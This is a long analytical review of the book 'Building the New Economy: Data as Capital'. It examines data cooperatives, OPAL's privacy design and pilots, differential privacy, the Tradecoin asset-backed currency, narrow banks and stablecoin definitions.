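# "Building the New Economy: Data as Capital", edited by Alex Pentland, Alexander Lipton and Thomas Hardjono

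## The book, its argument and its reviewers

*Building the New Economy: Data as Capital* is a fourteen-chapter book about who should control personal data and what digital money, computer networks and legal rules an economy built on such data would need. Its three editors wrote much of it. Alex "Sandy" Pentland, a pioneer of computational social science (the study of human behaviour through large data sets), helped create the MIT Media Lab and now works at Stanford University, according to Stanford HAI's *Sandy Pentland* (2025). Alexander Lipton is a mathematician and a former managing director at Bank of America. Thomas Hardjono works on digital identity and data security, and at the time of the draft was chief technology officer of Connection Science, the MIT research programme that Pentland founded.

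MIT Press first put the book online as an unfinished draft in the Works in Progress series. MIT's business school announced the draft in a press release on 22 May 2020 (MIT Sloan, *Building the New Economy*, 2020). The print edition followed on 12 October 2021 (Pentland, Lipton and Hardjono, *Building the New Economy*, 2021). The press release and the 2020 reviews use only the main title, so "Data as Capital" may be a later addition.

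Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a technology writer, describes the draft's four parts in a June 2020 essay. The parts correspond fairly well to the practical tasks the editors set themselves.

| Part | What it covers | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The human perspective | Data cooperatives | Pool personal data and learn from it without releasing it |
| Resilient systems | Finance, health and digital identity | Make finance less fragile and health systems quicker to react |
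| Data and AI | Interoperability of distributed systems | Let separately run ledgers exchange data and assets |
| Legal algorithms | Law carried out by computers, in one closing chapter | Write legal rules as algorithms that people can test |

A data cooperative is a member-owned organisation that manages its members' personal data for their benefit. A ledger is a record of transactions. The book also has a chapter on stablecoins, which are digital units meant to hold a steady price.

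### The argument from history

Pentland opens the book by arguing that wars, pandemics and major new technologies have historically forced people, businesses and the state to strike a new bargain. Wladawsky-Berger, who quotes the opening chapter, reports two examples. Mass manufacturing in the early twentieth century led to rules on pay and working conditions, health standards for factory-made food, and laws against monopoly. The decades after the Second World War brought wider access to higher education, progress on race and gender, and more public money for science. In 2020 Pentland saw the pandemic coincide with a second disruption, the spread of digital data, cryptographic systems and AI.

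The book's first part recounts that when industry and then consumer banking put great power in the hands of firms such as Standard Oil and J.P. Morgan, citizens formed trade unions and cooperative banks to represent them. In an April 2021 interview, Oliver Wyman Forum's *The Data Economy We Need*, Pentland said that big banks exploited farmers in the 1870s, so the farmers set up their own banks, that workers likewise organized against big industry around 1900, and that "a couple of Silicon Valley guys" have now taken over data. The editors propose data cooperatives as a modern counterpart to the union or the credit union (a bank owned by its depositors). They regard credit unions as a natural home for these cooperatives because credit unions already have almost 100 million members in the United States and a legal mandate to look after those members' digital records.

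This precedent is useful but incomplete. Most of the bargains on Pentland's list needed legislation: antitrust law, food rules, labour law and federal charters. Yet in *It is time to build a new economy*, his essay on the book's argument, Pentland held that making institutions more resilient "does not require a new institution or law". Local communities could do it by forming coalitions and learning from shared data. His example was the networks of doctors who pooled what they knew about AIDS and infant care and, by his account, cut death rates tenfold. In *Building a Trustworthy Economy*, a set of slides from July of the same year, Pentland (2020) instead wrote "Need new institutions" and proposed data unions to monitor both companies and government. The slides fit the history better. Doctors who share results have a common aim, whereas a farmer and a bank, or a user and an advertising platform,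 have conflicting interests that goodwill between neighbours does not resolve.

Pentland himself has described how this precedent later declined. In *How decentralized systems can help rebuild local communities*, published in the same month as the print edition, Pentland (2021) recalled that community cooperatives once built 56% of the US electricity grid. But from the 1980s onwards central databases made it cheap to run many places from one office, and over the next decades more than half of the country's community financial institutions disappeared. Economies of scale thus greatly weakened the counterweight that the book takes as its model, and a data cooperative would face the same pressure.

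Pentland's answer is partly about values and partly about technology. On values, he predicted in the MIT Sloan release that after the pandemic people would "value local resilience more than global efficiency". In his view, uniform policies always fail places that are unlike the average, and a single central system exposes everyone to the same failure. The release's example of local initiative is a hydroelectric scheme in Ladakh, which India administers, though the release places it in Pakistan. Residents and businesses there pay for the dam by buying digital tokens that entitle them to future electricity. On technology, he goes further in his 2021 article and argues that little trade-off remains between resilience and efficiency, because distributed networks can now be as cheap to run as central ones. His evidence for this is thin. His first example is Akoya, a system for approving access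 to bank data, which was created by Fidelity Investments and the 18 largest US banks rather than by community institutions.

Parra-Moyano, Schmedders and Pentland, who wrote the book's third chapter, offer a better argument for collective bargaining over data than the historical one. *What Managers Need to Know About Data Exchanges* (2020) points out that people who sell their data separately also reveal things about others, which lowers the price of everybody's data. Suppose a hundred households on a street sell their electricity readings. The buyer can now guess the readings of the household next door and has little reason to pay for them. No single household can prevent this, but an association of all of them could.

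It is less clear what such an association could threaten to do. A worker on strike withholds the next hour of labour from the employer. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (Malchik and Feigenbaum, 2022), which credits Pentland and Hardjono with drawing the union analogy explicitly, includes a list of equivalents from earlier research. Users can withhold or delete their data, feed a company false data, or give their data to a competitor they prefer. Withholding data comes closest to a strike, but a company that already holds years of records loses only the newest ones, unless its users can also compel it to delete the old ones. A data union's bargaining power therefore depends on deletion rights, or on a company's steady need for new data, to a degree that has no real parallel in the history of labour.

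### Is data a form of capital?

The subtitle's claim is that data has become an input to production, like money and labour, and that society must settle who owns it and who receives the returns. The broad idea was already in circulation. The World Economic Forum had called personal data a new asset class in a 2011 report, cited in *Decentralized Data Infrastructures for the New Digital Economy* (Hardjono, 2021). *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Chinese government has officially listed data as a factor of production, after land, labour, capital and entrepreneurship.

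The book's contributors are less sure that data is like capital than its title suggests. Lan Zou, who reviewed the draft in AIhub's *Book review* (2020), reports the view in chapter 3 that data is "non-fungible", which sets it apart from labour, oil and capital. A good is fungible if any unit of it will do as well as any other. Parra-Moyano and his co-authors explain that it doesn't matter to a firm which dollar of investment it receives, but it matters a lot to a firm training an algorithm to detect an illness whether a megabyte holds medical records or street maps. They list other differences: data goes out of date faster than machines or skills do, is worth little in small amounts, is often created jointly by a platform and its user, and carries rights of consent that a person keeps after handing it over.

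Part of the trouble is that "capital" can mean either money to invest or the machines, buildings and tools that the money buys. Unlike money, data is not fungible, but a lathe is not interchangeable with a delivery van either, and both are capital. Chapter 3's objection therefore weakens the subtitle less than it first appears to. It more seriously weakens the comparison with money, which Pentland relies on when he compares data cooperatives to banks.

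Pentland has described data inconsistently. MIT IDE's *Q&A with Sandy Pentland* (2019) says he and his co-authors wanted to replace an "asset-based understanding" of data control with collective rights. The July 2020 slides call data and AI "major means of production" but "more like land than money", because data is valuable only in aggregate, its value depends on context, and its holder sells control of it rather than possession. In April 2021 he told the Oliver Wyman Forum that "data is much like money", on the grounds that money, too, is valuable only when enough of it is in one place, which is why people formed banks. Value in aggregate is thus given first as a reason why data is unlike money and later as the reason why it is like money. It can't support both conclusions, and probably supports neither well, since steel and electricity are also of little use by the gram or the watt-second.

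Zhang and colleagues compare data with the four classic factors on eleven properties, such as whether one can divide, trade or reuse a factor, or copy it for almost nothing. In a row-by-row count, data matches entrepreneurship (by which they mean innovation and technology) on eight properties, land on six, labour on five and capital goods on four. The count is crude, because the properties are not equally important and some of the entries are debatable. For instance, Zhang and colleagues class data as lasting, while Parra-Moyano and colleagues stress how fast it goes stale. Still, the count gives some support to Pentland's July position over his April one, and it suggests that data is most similar to ideas.

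The most important property of data here is that it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves it intact for everyone else. Only one engineer can burn a given barrel of oil, but a thousand hospitals can train software on the same X-rays at the same time. Land, labour, machines and money are all rival. Parra-Moyano and colleagues include non-rivalry among the differences they list and cite the two economists who have worked out its consequences.

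Those economists are Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) models an economy in which firms make goods from labour and data, and people's purchases generate data as a by-product. Sharing data brings large gains because every firm could use all of it at once. But if firms own the data, they make two mistakes from society's point of view. They use all the data they hold on their customers, because they do not bear the loss of privacy, and they sell too little of it to other firms, because a competitor with their data is more likely to drive them out of business. Each firm sells data up to the point where the income from one more sale equals the cost of that added risk. The risk matters to shareholders, but not in the same way to society, since another firm takes over the product.

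Drivers who own their data have no stake in Tesla's survival, so they would sell the same driving records to Tesla and its rival Waymo, holding back only what they prefer to keep private. In *Consumers should own their data*, a plain-language account of the work, Jones and Tonetti report that consumer ownership gives better results over a very wide range of assumptions and often comes close to the best possible outcome. Where firm ownership does better, the advantage is small.

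This is the strongest economic support for the editors' position, and it rests on the property that makes data least like capital. But Jones and Tonetti assume a middleman who buys everyone's data, resells it and makes no profit, so their model leaves out the difficulties of valuation and bargaining that Parra-Moyano and colleagues describe. *Is data nonrivalrous*, a critique published by the Center for Growth and Opportunity, also makes the fair objection that the result depends on how data and rivalry are defined. A trading firm that shares a market signal with its competitors keeps the file but loses most of the profit. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a negative externality, a cost that one user's access imposes on another.

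This argument is also in tension with the one from history. Unions have traditionally raised wages in part by limiting the supply of labour, while the gains that Jones and Tonetti find come from selling data as widely as possible. The two are compatible if a cooperative bargains over price and then sells to every buyer who pays, but not if it holds data back to keep the price up or signs an exclusive contract with the highest bidder. A real cooperative could sign such a contract, although consumers in the model cannot.

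The capital analogy still raises a question about distribution. If data raises output, somebody collects the gain, and at present that is whichever company recorded the data, a default that nobody voted for. The analogy does not establish who should collect it instead. According to *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026), treating personal data as a factor of production describes its economic function and leaves its moral and legal status open. Other labels imply other owners. Malchik and Feigenbaum describe a school of thought, associated with Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, that regards data as labour, so companies owe users something like a wage for producing it. Someone who regards data as capital will instead look for a return on an asset, and may end up giving most to those who already have the most valuable records. The editors want ordinary people to hold both the data and the returns.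 To justify that, they need a premise about fairness, or the efficiency argument from non-rivalry, in addition to the capital analogy.

### Reviews and press coverage

Few people have reviewed the book, and the reviews are favourable. Zou's review, from September 2020, is the most detailed. She summarises five chapters, on shared data, health IT, stablecoins, interoperability and legal algorithms, and finds the book "well worth a read", particularly for its broad view of what technology can offer society. Her only reservation is that a nationwide system for health data would raise ethical, legal and social issues. She reports chapter 3's statement that data is unlike capital but does not discuss how it affects the rest of the argument.

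Wladawsky-Berger's essay describes all four parts of the book with approval, and a version of it ran in *The Wall Street Journal*. MIT News, which noted the newspaper piece, identified him as a visiting lecturer at the university. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) later mentioned a long affiliation with Pentland's Connection Science, and he had written a chapter with Pentland and Hardjono for an earlier MIT Press volume in 2019. These ties do not make his summary inaccurate, but it is closer to a colleague's introduction than to an independent judgement. He also repeats *The Economist*'s comparison of data with oil, which chapter 3 rejects.

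Press coverage focused on local control. Veronica Combs's *MIT professor wants to shift power to the people*, on the technology site TechRepublic, described the plan for residents of a town or city to pool their data in cooperatives and use it to tailor health care and banking to local needs.

The print edition drew less comment. Pentland and Lipton discussed it in an interview on the New Books in Finance podcast, *Alex Pentland and Alexander Lipton, "Building the New Economy"*. A conference at Stanford devoted a day to its theme in November 2022, with Pentland as the keynote speaker, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Professor Pentland is the keynote speaker for Building the New Economy* (2022). No scholarly journal seems to have reviewed it. Both substantial reviews discuss the 2020 draft, and neither reviewer compares the book's designs with a working system or asks whether anyone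 had yet run a data cooperative at scale.

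## Pooling personal data and answering questions from it

The book first covers how people can pool their data and learn from it while the records stay where they are. Chapter 2, by Pentland and Hardjono, proposes data cooperatives for this. Their earlier paper, *Data Cooperatives* (Hardjono and Pentland, 2019), describes the procedure using the example of ride-hailing drivers, who cannot easily tell whether colleagues earn more on similar routes. If enough drivers pool what their phones record, they can find out.

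1. Each member gathers copies of their data in a personal data store, a repository that they control. Software on a phone can do the copying, or the member can upload files. Members can delete data or suspend access, and they may keep the store at the cooperative or elsewhere.
2. The members agree on bylaws and elect the leadership. The cooperative is their fiduciary, meaning that the law obliges it to act in their interest.
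3. The cooperative vets each algorithm for privacy violations, bias and discrimination before anyone may run it.
4. It explains the algorithm in lay terms, and each member decides whether to allow it.
5. The cooperative sends the algorithm to the data stores, where it runs. No record leaves its store.
6. Only a "safe" answer goes back to whoever asked. By default that means an aggregate, such as an average. An answer about one person requires that person's informed consent.

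The rules for vetting algorithms, running them and returning answers come from Open Algorithms (OPAL), which the MIT Media Lab developed with partners including Imperial College London and the phone company Orange.

Consent to an algorithm is better than consent to share data. A driver who hands over a file has to trust the recipient with every later use of it, whereas here she agrees only to a calculation of average hourly pay by district. But she may face dozens of such requests, each needing some grasp of statistics, so most members will probably follow the cooperative's advice, which makes its fiduciary duty more important than the consent form. Hardjono and Pentland also want the terms to bind the cloud companies that handle requests along the way. They propose User-Managed Access, an extension of a common authorization standard, which requires each company to identify itself and accept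 the terms before it gets access.

The stores hold copies, though, and Uber keeps its originals. Drivers learn more by pooling their data, without reducing what the company knows.

### Credit unions and the loan example

Credit unions appealed to Hardjono and Pentland as hosts for data cooperatives because they have many members and because small credit unions already share their computing. One in Vermont can join with one in Texas and one in California to hire a common service provider, so a data store added to that provider's platform would reach the members of all three. Hardjono and Pentland therefore predicted that the spread of data cooperatives could be "surprisingly quick and easy". The president of MIT's credit union co-wrote an early white paper on the idea, according to MIT IDE, and an MIT consortium had built pilot versions by February 2019.

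The main worked example is a car loan. Ana, a driver, applies to a lender that wants proof of her income and spending over five years. Today the lender would go to a credit bureau such as Equifax. In the example, Ana instead asks her cooperative to run algorithms on her data store. The cooperative writes a statement of the result, perhaps that her income exceeded her spending in every year, and signs it with a private cryptographic key so that the lender can check who issued it. The statement expires quickly, applies only to this loan and carries legal terms against passing it on. If the lender wants to know more, Ana and the cooperative can repeat the process, but the cooperative may never start it without her.

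The lender learns much less about Ana than it would from five years of bank statements. But she can delete records from her own store, and Hardjono and Pentland do not explain how the cooperative could vouch that nothing is missing. Banks and employers could address this by signing and numbering the records they issue, so that gaps show. The expiry date binds only a lender that respects the terms, and a loan officer may still remember the answer after that date. If a credit union hosts the cooperative, it may also be the lender. It would then owe Ana loyalty as keeper of her data but have a reason, as her creditor, to learn as much about her as it can.

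### Data exchanges and health records

Chapter 3 applies the same design to trade in data. An article its three authors wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review describes data exchanges, which are platforms that collect data from many sources and let outsiders run algorithms on it. A foundation, a company or a cooperative can run one. In the article's example, a drug company wants to train an algorithm that detects an illness early. It pays an exchange that holds medical records from volunteers, runs its code there, and never sees a record it could link to a patient. The patients see when the exchange uses their data and how much the company pays, and they receive a share in fees or medical services.

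This fits awkwardly with chapter 2's model. Hardjono and Pentland write that a cooperative's goal "is not to 'monetize'" its members' data. They want it to share insights among members and use them to negotiate discounts. Parra-Moyano and his co-authors expect cooperatives to charge what the market will bear and turn members into "data entrepreneurs". A board with a fiduciary duty could defend either policy, but the two lead to different decisions about which algorithms to admit, because the second gives the board a reason to approve a paying customer's algorithm.

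Chapter 7 applies the design to health care, where hospitals, laboratories and patients each hold part of the record. Zou's summary for AIhub lists six principles, four of which are close to those in the 2019 preprint: move the algorithm to the data, never export the data, have experts vet the algorithms, and default to safe answers. The other two are encryption during computation as well as storage, and a decentralized architecture in which consent works across institutions. The chapter's main example of the need for this design is the Precision Medicine Initiative, which President Obama announced in 2015 and which set out to recruit at least a million people who would share DNA, medical records and data from their phones.

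*Genie* (2018) is a platform that applies OPAL to genetic data. Its algorithms run inside a sealed-off part of the processor, anyone can inspect the code, and the platform logs every run in a record that nobody can alter, such as a blockchain. In 2021, Hardjono also made continuous auditing one of his goals for decentralized data systems. A log helps catch an algorithm that nobody approved, but it is much less useful against someone who asks only approved questions.

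### How averages leak

Two aggregate answers that each look safe can together reveal one person's earnings. Ten drivers, including Ana, earn $22.00 an hour on average. A second query shows that the other nine average $21.50. The ten earn $220.00 an hour between them and the nine earn $193.50, so Ana earns $26.50 an hour.

Many systems refuse to answer questions about groups below a minimum size. Both groups here would pass a minimum of five, and raising the minimum doesn't help, because with exact averages the subtraction works just as well on groups of 1,000 and 999. Vetting the algorithm doesn't help much either, because calculating average pay is harmless when done once. The leak comes from a pair of answers, which two different companies might hold and compare. A leak can also happen by accident. If Ana leaves the cooperative and it recalculates last month's average without her, anyone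 with both reports can work out her pay.

The usual defence is to add random noise. Suppose each average is off by about $1. To work out Ana's pay, the attacker multiplies the averages by ten and nine, which multiplies the errors too, so the estimate is typically off by about $13, enough to hide her actual pay. But if the system draws fresh noise each time, the attacker can ask both questions a hundred times and average the answers, which reduces the error to about $1.35. If the system always gives the same noisy answer to the same question, the attacker can reword the question.

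Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that a system which answers enough questions with too little noise lets an attacker reconstruct almost the whole database. In 2019 Andrea Gadotti, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues attacked Diffix, a commercial system that adds the same noise each time a question is repeated, and inferred private attributes in four real data sets with over 90% accuracy. Gadotti and de Montjoye also worked on OPAL's software, so its builders knew that aggregation alone was not enough. *OPAL* (Oehmichen, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes several layers of privacy protection around the system's algorithm for population density.

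Differential privacy puts a number on the protection. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 1, one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7. Each further answer uses up part of a total allowance, or privacy budget, for ε. The cost in accuracy depends on how many people are in the pool and how many questions it must answer. If hourly pay lies between $0 and $50, one driver can shift the average of n drivers by at most $50/n, and the standard method (Laplace noise, with the budget split evenly) gives these errors for a total ε of 1:

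| Drivers in the pool | Questions answered | Typical error in each average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | $7.07 |
| 1,000 | 1 | $0.07 |
| 1,000 | 10 | $0.71 |
| 1,000 | 100 | $7.07 |

Better accounting methods allow more questions within the same privacy budget, but small pools are still at a disadvantage. A ten-driver cooperative can't publish a useful average under this guarantee, and one with a thousand members has to limit how many questions it answers. The limit must apply to all customers together, since they can combine their answers. This is awkward for a book that favours small local communities, because large pools can answer more questions accurately with the same level of privacy.

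The amount of noise also affects who joins. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (2026), which cites the 2019 preprint as a model of decentralized sharing, treats this amount as a choice data-sharing groups must make. With more noise, members give up less privacy by taking part, but the results they joined for are less accurate.

### When the answer is a trained model

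The drug company in chapter 3 wants a trained algorithm, which is also an answer that leaves the store. Unlike an average, a trained model may have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, enough to hold parts of individual records. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of verbatim passages of training text from the language model GPT-2, including people's names and contact details. Under OPAL's rule, a cooperative should therefore treat a model as unsafe to release until someone has tested it or trained it in a way that limits memorization.

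Consent also becomes harder to withdraw when the data is used to train a model. Hardjono and Pentland cite the right to withdraw consent under the EU's data protection law. Withdrawal works tolerably well for averages, because the next calculation leaves Ana out. But a model trained last year still contains whatever it learned from her, and the only sure way to remove that is to retrain it without her data. A cooperative can write retraining dates into its contracts, but it can't recall a model that a customer has already copied.

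Federated training is the closest match to OPAL among the standard methods. Each store or hospital trains the model on its own records and sends only its changes to the model's parameters to a central computer, which averages them. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* gives the example of Moonshot, a network of hospital-owned machines for building AI without gathering patient data in one place. Federated training leaves no central collection of records to steal. The finished model can still memorize records, however, and the changes can reveal them unless the hospitals encrypt the changes or add noise.

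Differential privacy addresses memorization. The trainer caps how much any one example can change the model and adds noise to each change, so that the result would be nearly the same without that example. This also eases some of the problem of withdrawal, since the model never depended much on Ana's data. But the model performs much worse. Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained this way, in September 2025 and said it performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Its guarantee also covered only short stretches of text, so a person whose details appear in many documents gets weaker protection. A cooperative would need to cap the influence of all of a member's data together. Even then, the model could learn that drivers from a certain district are poor credit risks, and a lender could use that against Ana whether or not she took part.

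### What OPAL's pilots delivered

OPAL's main test began in 2017, with telephone records from the operators Sonatel in Senegal and Telefónica in Colombia. According to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *OPAL Case Study*, certified algorithms ran on the operators' servers, using records without names, and selected users received only aggregated statistics. The project had a seed grant of $250,000 and then €1.5 million from the French development agency.

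According to SDSN's *Participatory Design of Data-Projects*, the pilots were due to finish by mid-2018. Around the end of that year, the whole platform worked on real data from Senegal but was still undergoing security tests. Colombia had servers, three years of phone records and a demonstration version. The first outside users had plans, such as mapping weekly markets in Senegal, but no findings yet. The team hoped to reach up to ten countries by 2025.

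That expansion did not happen as planned. In early 2020 OPAL's founders asked Flowminder, a non-profit that analyses phone data, to take over the work with mobile operators. Flowminder's *OPAL programme* describes a service in Haiti that still runs computations behind the operator's firewall but uses Flowminder's own software. It says routine use is rare because legal approval is slow and operators lack capacity and a financial incentive.

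In Senegal, Data-Pop Alliance, one of OPAL's founders, won a place on a humanitarian innovation programme in 2023 and planned a "minimum viable product" using Sonatel's data by the end of 2024. The pilot had been building a minimum viable product with the same operator six years earlier. Data-Pop Alliance's *OPAL for Public Data and Good* now presents OPAL as a system for coordinating disaster relief, with a flood pilot in Senegal. One of the projects it lists as proof that the technology works, in Morocco, used Google search trends, satellite images and a Facebook survey, none of which requires sending code to a locked database.

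The pilots also tested only half of the book's design. The phone company held the data, and subscribers had no cooperative to represent them. Local ethics councils and the data protection authorities gave approval instead. In Colombia, the foundation Ideas para la Paz represented civil society on the ethics council and was also one of the platform's first users. One of its proposed uses was to identify prisons linked to phone extortion. That may be a good use of the data, but the foundation's interest in the results made it a poor substitute for a fiduciary.

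### The record of data cooperatives

In 2020, Parra-Moyano and his co-authors named four "established data cooperatives", including TheGoodData and the European Data Union. A year later, in the Oliver Wyman Forum interview, Douglas Elliott asked Pentland whether there were successful examples. "The short answer is not really," Pentland replied, though he added that there was a great deal of activity. He also thought people might easily belong to six cooperatives, each for a different part of their lives. In December 2021, the World Economic Forum's *Why measuring the value of data really matters* quoted the book's line that "We are in transition from big data to shared data."

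The transition has been slow. For the Project Liberty Institute, which favours the model, Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners and held a workshop. *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* still concluded that organizations founded as data cooperatives were "largely in the developmental stage". Its list of better-known examples includes none of the four named in 2020.

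Money is part of the reason, because venture capitalists expect to sell their stake at a profit, while a cooperative exists to keep ownership with its members. User Cooperative, a web browser start-up in the report, shows how hard it is to combine growth with democracy. It plans to pay members dividends in proportion to their clicks, and gives each member one vote. To guard against an early takeover, however, it won't let members vote until it has 1.5 million of them and $15 million in cumulative revenue.

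In *Data Cooperatives*, a review from Geneva, Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025) concentrate on coordination, scale and member engagement. They observe that farmers in a dairy cooperative mostly want the same thing, while people who pool personal data may disagree about privacy and about whether to sell at all. Large memberships slow decisions, and elected councils speed them up but reduce each member's influence. Members drift away if they see no tangible benefit. These claims are plausible, but the review offers arguments from the literature and no figures on turnout or departures, so it's hard to tell which problem matters most.

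The Kerala Food Platform in India suggests that the benefit to people who contribute data matters a good deal. Farmers enter their own data and in return can see pooled data from other growers and sell their crops above the market price. The pilot worked through an existing cooperative bank with more than 1,000 registered farmers and had the state government's support.

Credit unions later began to pool data, though on different terms from those in the book. By 2025 they had over 142 million US members, but Nicole and colleagues report that sharing data between them was still legally and technically difficult. Several credit unions set up the Credit Union Data Exchange in 2023 with a research institute and a technology firm. Each credit union uploads its records, the exchange removes identifying details and pools the rest, and approved investors, retailers and financial technology firms can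 pay for access to aggregated information. The revenue goes to running costs and to the credit unions, whose executives fill the exchange's board. Members have a say only through their own credit union, and the published description includes no step at which they approve an algorithm.

Driver's Seat, a cooperative for ride-hailing drivers, is the closest match to the 2019 preprint's own example. Its work now continues as part of the Workers' Algorithm Observatory at Princeton University, which suggests that drivers' data alone did not pay for a lasting organization.

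MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative that started in 2015, has lasted longer. Members store copies of their medical records, genomes and phone data with it, and decide who may use which data. According to Public Seminar's *Data Cooperatives for Pandemic Times*, a member could share everything with her doctor, give a non-profit cancer institute only medical and dietary information, and refuse a drug company. Mendonça and colleagues call MIDATA the most famous data cooperative. It follows the book's approach to ownership and fiduciary duty, but its members grant access to the data itself, whereas OPAL would return only an answer.

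Mozilla Data Collective, which opened in 2025, goes further in that direction for AI training data. Communities publish data sets there, such as recordings of speech in their own languages, and set the terms on which developers may download them. This suits people who want AI to work in their language and do not mind the recordings circulating, but it would not suit Ana's pay records, because only the licence protects a file once a developer has it.

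## Issuing asset-backed digital money and connecting ledgers

The editors want communities to issue their own money as well as manage their own data, so they designed Tradecoin, a digital currency that a group of sponsors backs with a shared pool of assets. *Digital trade coin* (Lipton, Hardjono and Pentland, 2018) describes an early version, and chapter 6 of the book, *The Tradecoin System* (Lipton, Hardjono and Pentland, 2021), gives the fuller design. The editors mainly intend Tradecoin for groups of small countries that want a counterweight to the dollar and other reserve currencies. *Towards a Design Philosophy for Interoperable Blockchain Systems* (Hardjono, Lipton and Pentland, 2018) also mentions farmers who pool their crops, a use closer to the book's aim of local resilience.

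Tradecoin runs on distributed ledgers, which are records of transactions that several parties keep in agreement, with no single keeper. It works as follows.

1. Sponsors contribute assets that they already have in storage, such as oil, gold, metals or grain, and prove that they own them.
2. An administrator, acting for the sponsors' consortium, records the assets on one ledger and issues coins in proportion. The consortium holds back some of each sponsor's coins as a reserve.
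3. Sponsors can trade or lend their coins to each other on another ledger, once the administrator approves the release.
4. A member of the public pays ordinary money into a narrow bank, a bank that makes no risky loans. The bank passes the money on to the sponsors.
5. In return the buyer receives e-cash, which the coins back, and spends it in shops. The shop deposits it with the consortium.
6. Anyone who returns coins to the administrator gets money back. The administrator sells a matching share of the pool, and the narrow bank pays out the proceeds.

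People who hold the currency depend on the oil and grain that back it. The safety of the bank in step 4 does little to protect them, because the bank doesn't keep the public's cash. *Cryptocurrencies and the Future of Money* (2021) describes a version in which the cash stays on deposit at the bank but belongs to the sponsors, who can withdraw it.

The e-cash also differs from cash in that a shop can't spend what it receives and must return it to the consortium. The customer is anonymous to the shop, but the consortium knows both of them, and each payment leaves a ledger entry that points back to the withdrawal. Lipton, Pentland and Hardjono (2018), in *Narrow banks and fiat-backed digital coins*, had warned that a widely used digital currency could enable a surveillance state, and had argued that small payments must be anonymous except in rare cases such as serious criminal investigations.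 Their Tradecoin design nevertheless lets the consortium trace payments to customers.

### How the price mechanism works

Suppose there are 100 million coins and the pool is worth $100 million, so each coin has $1 of assets behind it. If the market price slips to $0.96, a trader can buy a million coins for $960,000 and return them to the administrator for $1 million. The trader gains $40,000 before fees, and the buying pushes the price back up. If the price rises to $1.05, a sponsor can buy $1 million of commodities, add them to the pool in exchange for a million new coins, and sell the coins for $1.05 million. The selling pushes the price back down.

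These trades keep the coin's price close to the value of the pool, but not to the dollar. If the pool loses 10% of its value, the backing for each coin falls from $1 to $0.90. The coin's price should fall to about the same level, so $0.96 would be too high. Oil lost more than half its value in the first months of 2020, and a coin backed largely by oil would have fallen with it.

The price floor is also weaker than the example implies. Lipton and colleagues argue that neither the pool nor the bank can fail through market or liquidity risk, because assets fully cover the coins, but the administrator has to sell those assets to pay holders. If a hurried sale of grain and metal fetches 10% less than the quoted price, a returned coin yields $0.90, so nobody gains by buying at $0.96. The discount is likely to be largest when many holders want to redeem their coins at once.

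The ceiling depends on the sponsors. Any one of them can profit by adding assets when the price is high, but as a group they also own coins and set the policy on releasing new ones, so they may not want to end a premium quickly.

The editors' main precedent is WIR, a currency that a Swiss cooperative has run since 1934. It grew from 16 members to more than 60,000, mostly small businesses. The cooperative creates new WIR by making loans against collateral. Members agree to accept it at par with the Swiss franc, and a firm that leaves must spend its remaining WIR inside the network. WIR has therefore lasted without a promise to pay out francs on demand, so it is good evidence for mutual credit among businesses but weak evidence for Tradecoin's redemption mechanism. *Reducing the Volatility of Cryptocurrencies* (2021) describes Tradecoin as still in development at MIT.

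### Narrow banks

Chapter 8 is about fiat-backed tokens, which are digital coins that represent ordinary government-issued money. The 2018 article on the same subject describes a narrow bank that issues one digital coin for each dollar it takes in. The bank holds only central-bank reserves or similarly safe assets, such as short-term government debt.

The table shows why this matters in a run. Depositors withdraw $50 from each bank. The ordinary bank has only $10 in cash, so it raises the other $40 by selling $50 of loans at a 20% discount.

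| | Ordinary bank, before | Ordinary bank, after | Narrow bank, before | Narrow bank, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash and reserves | $10 | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Loans | $90 | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| Deposits owed | $92 | $42 | $96 | $46 |
| Capital | $8 | −$2 | $4 | $4 |

The ordinary bank is now insolvent, although none of its borrowers has defaulted. In practice, deposit insurance and emergency central bank loans usually prevent this, and Lipton and colleagues see it as an advantage that a narrow bank needs neither. A narrow bank can still fail through fraud or hacking, or if it quietly stops being narrow. The Bank of Amsterdam received its charter as a narrow bank in 1609, later began secretly lending its reserves, and failed in 1791.

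The main objection to narrow banks is that they would draw deposits away from banks that lend, especially in a crisis, when people look for safety and lenders can least afford to lose funds. Lipton and colleagues reply that a narrow bank's capital limits the deposits it can accept. If rules require capital of 4% of assets, $1 billion of capital supports at most $25 billion of assets. They also expect credit to come from separate lending companies, funded by investors who knowingly accept the risk.

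The reply about capital is weak because a narrow bank can raise more capital. Lipton and colleagues themselves expect narrow banks to offer investors a "very attractive return on equity", which would make raising it easy. Their better argument is that they want only a few narrow banks alongside ordinary ones, and that keeping the payment system working in a crisis is worth lenders losing some cheap funding.

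The US Federal Reserve has taken the objection seriously. A company called TNB USA wanted to take deposits from large institutions and hold them all at the Fed, and in 2018 it sued the New York Fed for not giving it an account. In 2019 the Fed said that such firms could disrupt lending and financial stability. A judge dismissed the case in 2020. A narrow bank of this type needs an account at the central bank, so the central bank decides whether it can operate.

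### What counts as a stablecoin

People use the word "stablecoin" for many kinds of digital money. Lipton, Sardon and colleagues (2020), in *From Tether to Libra*, the preprint of chapter 11, propose a narrower meaning. For them, a stablecoin is a digital unit of value that meets three conditions:

- it is not itself a form of currency;
- people can use it without dealing directly with the issuer;
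- people can trade it on a secondary market, where its price stays fairly steady against a chosen currency.

WIR fails the third condition because its rules forbid trading it. Tradecoin's e-cash also fails because every payment ends with a deposit at the issuer. The coins that sponsors trade come closer, provided the pool holds its value against the chosen currency.

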